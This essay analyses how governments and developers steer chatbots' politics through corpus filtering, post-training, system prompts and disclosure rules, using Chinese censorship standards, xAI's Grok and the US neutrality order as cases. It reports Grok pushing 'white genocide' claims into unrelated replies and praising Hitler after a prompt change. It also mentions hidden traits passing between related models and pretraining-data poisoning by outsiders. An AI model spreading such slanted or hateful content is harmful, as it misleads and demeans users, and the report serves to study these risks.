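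A company's experiment suggests that the censorship doesn't spread easily to other models. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new model answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells customised models to companies worried about this problem. But the result fits research on subliminal learning, in which traits rarely passed between models that weren't closely related.

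The refusals are therefore much better documented than the effects of filtering, which nobody outside the companies can measure without an unfiltered version of the same model. The standard also gives developers a reason to keep some knowledge of forbidden subjects in their models. A model has to refuse prompts about subversion but answer ordinary questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it must be able to tell them apart. Rathi and Radford's model trained without medical documents failed a similar test.

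### Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's corpus

In June 2025 Musk announced on X, his social network, that his company xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". Grok would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain it on the result. If fully carried out, this plan would have changed pretraining itself. Musk also asked users to supply training material he called "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true.

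There is no public evidence that the retraining happened. xAI released Grok 4 less than three weeks after the announcement, which left no time to rewrite a corpus and pretrain a model on it. The company is not known to have documented such a corpus for any later version. The closest public product to a rewritten corpus is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, but even a large encyclopedia is a tiny part of a modern training corpus.

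Elbouanani and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia and Grokipedia suggests that rewritten text can shift a model's politics even when the subjects stay the same. But correcting text requires deciding what counts as an error, and a left-leaning Grok might leave left-leaning assumptions in place because it didn't flag them as errors. If xAI then trained the same Grok further on its own text, the teacher and student models would also be closely related, which is when hidden traits pass on most reliably.

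The changes shown to have affected Grok were much simpler. In May 2025 it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, but Ball and Hackemann describe it as a deliberate realignment to promote Musk's political agenda. The public record shows that someone changed the prompt, but not on whose behalf.

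In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the instruction and later attributed the episode to outdated instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. No one had trained Grok on new text in those hours. In terms of the mixture formula, the instructions had raised the weight of writers already in its corpus, and people who call themselves politically incorrect evidently include many antisemites. Someone who wants a model to be sceptical of progressive opinion can't assume that a short instruction will bring out only that scepticism.

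Grok's measured lean since then doesn't match Musk's stated aims. In the *Washington Post*'s test, 40% of Grok 4.3's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Grok may also have become less even-handed. On Anthropic's paired requests, Grok 4 scored 96% in 2025, but Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues ran them in 2026. Differences in the two teams' procedures could explain part of that drop. Neither test alone shows whether xAI has moved Grok to the right.

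### The US order on ideological neutrality

President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users want factual information, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Contracts must include both requirements, and agencies can charge a supplier for removing its model if the supplier breaks them and doesn't fix the problem.

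The order's neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, but the order sets no requirements for the political content of training data. Even a strong lean that a model picks up from the web isn't obviously intentional. The principle also exempts judgments that the user asked for or can readily find out about. A company could therefore give its model a conservative or progressive character and still comply, as long as it disclosed this.

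In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that requires agencies to obtain, at a minimum, documents that many developers already publish. These include an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the system. An agency that needs more can ask about pretraining and post-training, system prompts, content filters and tests for bias. Developers may therefore have to disclose information about their training data, but only to the agency buying the system, and the guidance doesn't require them to remove, add or rebalance any training documents.

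Agencies had until March 2026 to include these requirements in their purchasing procedures. It is unclear how strictly they have enforced them since. Public chatbots haven't converged on one form of neutrality. When the *Post* ran its test three months after the deadline, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still far apart. Agencies may use versions with different instructions, so the test is only a rough guide to what the government bought. Developers also had commercial reasons to train for even-handedness, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to the order.

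The order could still affect models indirectly, because a supplier that doesn't know how an agency will judge "ideological dogmas" may make its model avoid whole subjects to protect a contract. Ball and Hackemann count the administration's demand that companies drop instructions about diversity as an example of political pressure on AI in a democracy. The order's supporters could reply that removing a slanted instruction is the opposite of censorship. Which view is right depends on the instruction, and people could judge for themselves if it were published.

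### Safety methods as tools for censors

Ball and Hackemann argue more broadly that the methods developers use to make models safe can serve any purpose. A filter that removes instructions for making weapons can remove accounts of a massacre if someone changes the list of what to delete. Better methods give whoever sets the list more control. They say that governments, which can compel developers, and developers themselves are in a position to misuse this control.

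Governments and companies can try to control a model's politics at three points. Filtering the corpus changes what a model knows, but it takes enormous computing resources and access to the whole training process. Post-training takes fewer resources and its effects last, although further training can undo them. System prompts and output filters take few resources and work immediately, but they leave the underlying model unchanged. The Grok episodes fit this account well. The Chinese rules use all three, since the standard covers the corpus, the model and what users enter.

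Safety filters and censors' filters work in similar ways. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology with a blocklist followed by a classifier, and the Chinese standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords along with classifiers. A filter can search for the names, dates and places of a forbidden event much as it searches for technical terms in biology, but an outlook on wages or property is much harder to find. Better filtering therefore probably helps a government that wants to hide a particular massacre more than one that wants to make a model conservative or socialist.

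Ball and Hackemann argue that research on these methods should continue because models without safeguards can help criminals and have already contributed to suicides, and because the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision. They are answering the possible objection that a word processor doesn't check whether its user is writing an extremist pamphlet, so perhaps a model shouldn't either.

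The warning still applies even though a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has done. A ban only removes a service, while a filtered model keeps answering and its users may not notice what is missing. Ball and Hackemann partly accept that courts and constitutions protect people in democracies, but they point out that this protection depends on enforcement and that the US Constitution may even protect a private company's right to slant its own model.

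Another objection is that censors don't need safety researchers. China was filtering social media by keyword long before chatbots existed, and keeping new filtering methods secret would do little to stop it. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to recognise a filtered model. These are reasons to prefer Ball and Hackemann's own remedies (competition between models, better tests for suppressed information and more disclosure) to restricting the research, though they don't refute the argument about dual use.

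### Publishing what a corpus contains

Disclosure avoids the hardest problem in political filtering, because a developer can publish what is in a corpus without deciding what a neutral corpus would look like. It also removes no knowledge from the model. But disclosure doesn't change the model's answers, so it only helps if researchers, buyers or users act on what they learn.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks large developers to list the tenth of their crawled web domains that supplied the most content. Such a list would let outsiders see which newspapers, forums and state outlets a model had learned from. But none of the summaries that the AI Accountability Lab assessed named the websites, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is too general for readers to estimate the political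 balance of the training data.

Most of the copied Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites, so even a complete list of domains would not reveal it. A better option would be to let independent auditors search the corpus itself. They could match it against known texts and publish counts by subject and stance, and the developer would not have to release copyrighted documents. They could also look for manipulation, since Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that outsiders can plant text that ends up in future training corpora.

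These policies also differ in who receives the information. The Chinese central government's measures require providers to explain the sources and types of their training data to inspectors, who must keep trade secrets confidential. Chinese officials can therefore learn more about a corpus than the people who use the model. Under the US guidance, the information goes to the agency that buys a model. Only the EU rule is meant to inform the public.

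Changes made after pretraining caused both Grok episodes and probably most of the refusals by Chinese models, so a summary of the ​corpus would not explain them. Developers would also have to disclose their instructions, post-training goals and refusal rules. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the South Africa episode. When Grok praised Hitler two months later, reporters could read the prompt's line about politically incorrect claims and see when xAI deleted it.
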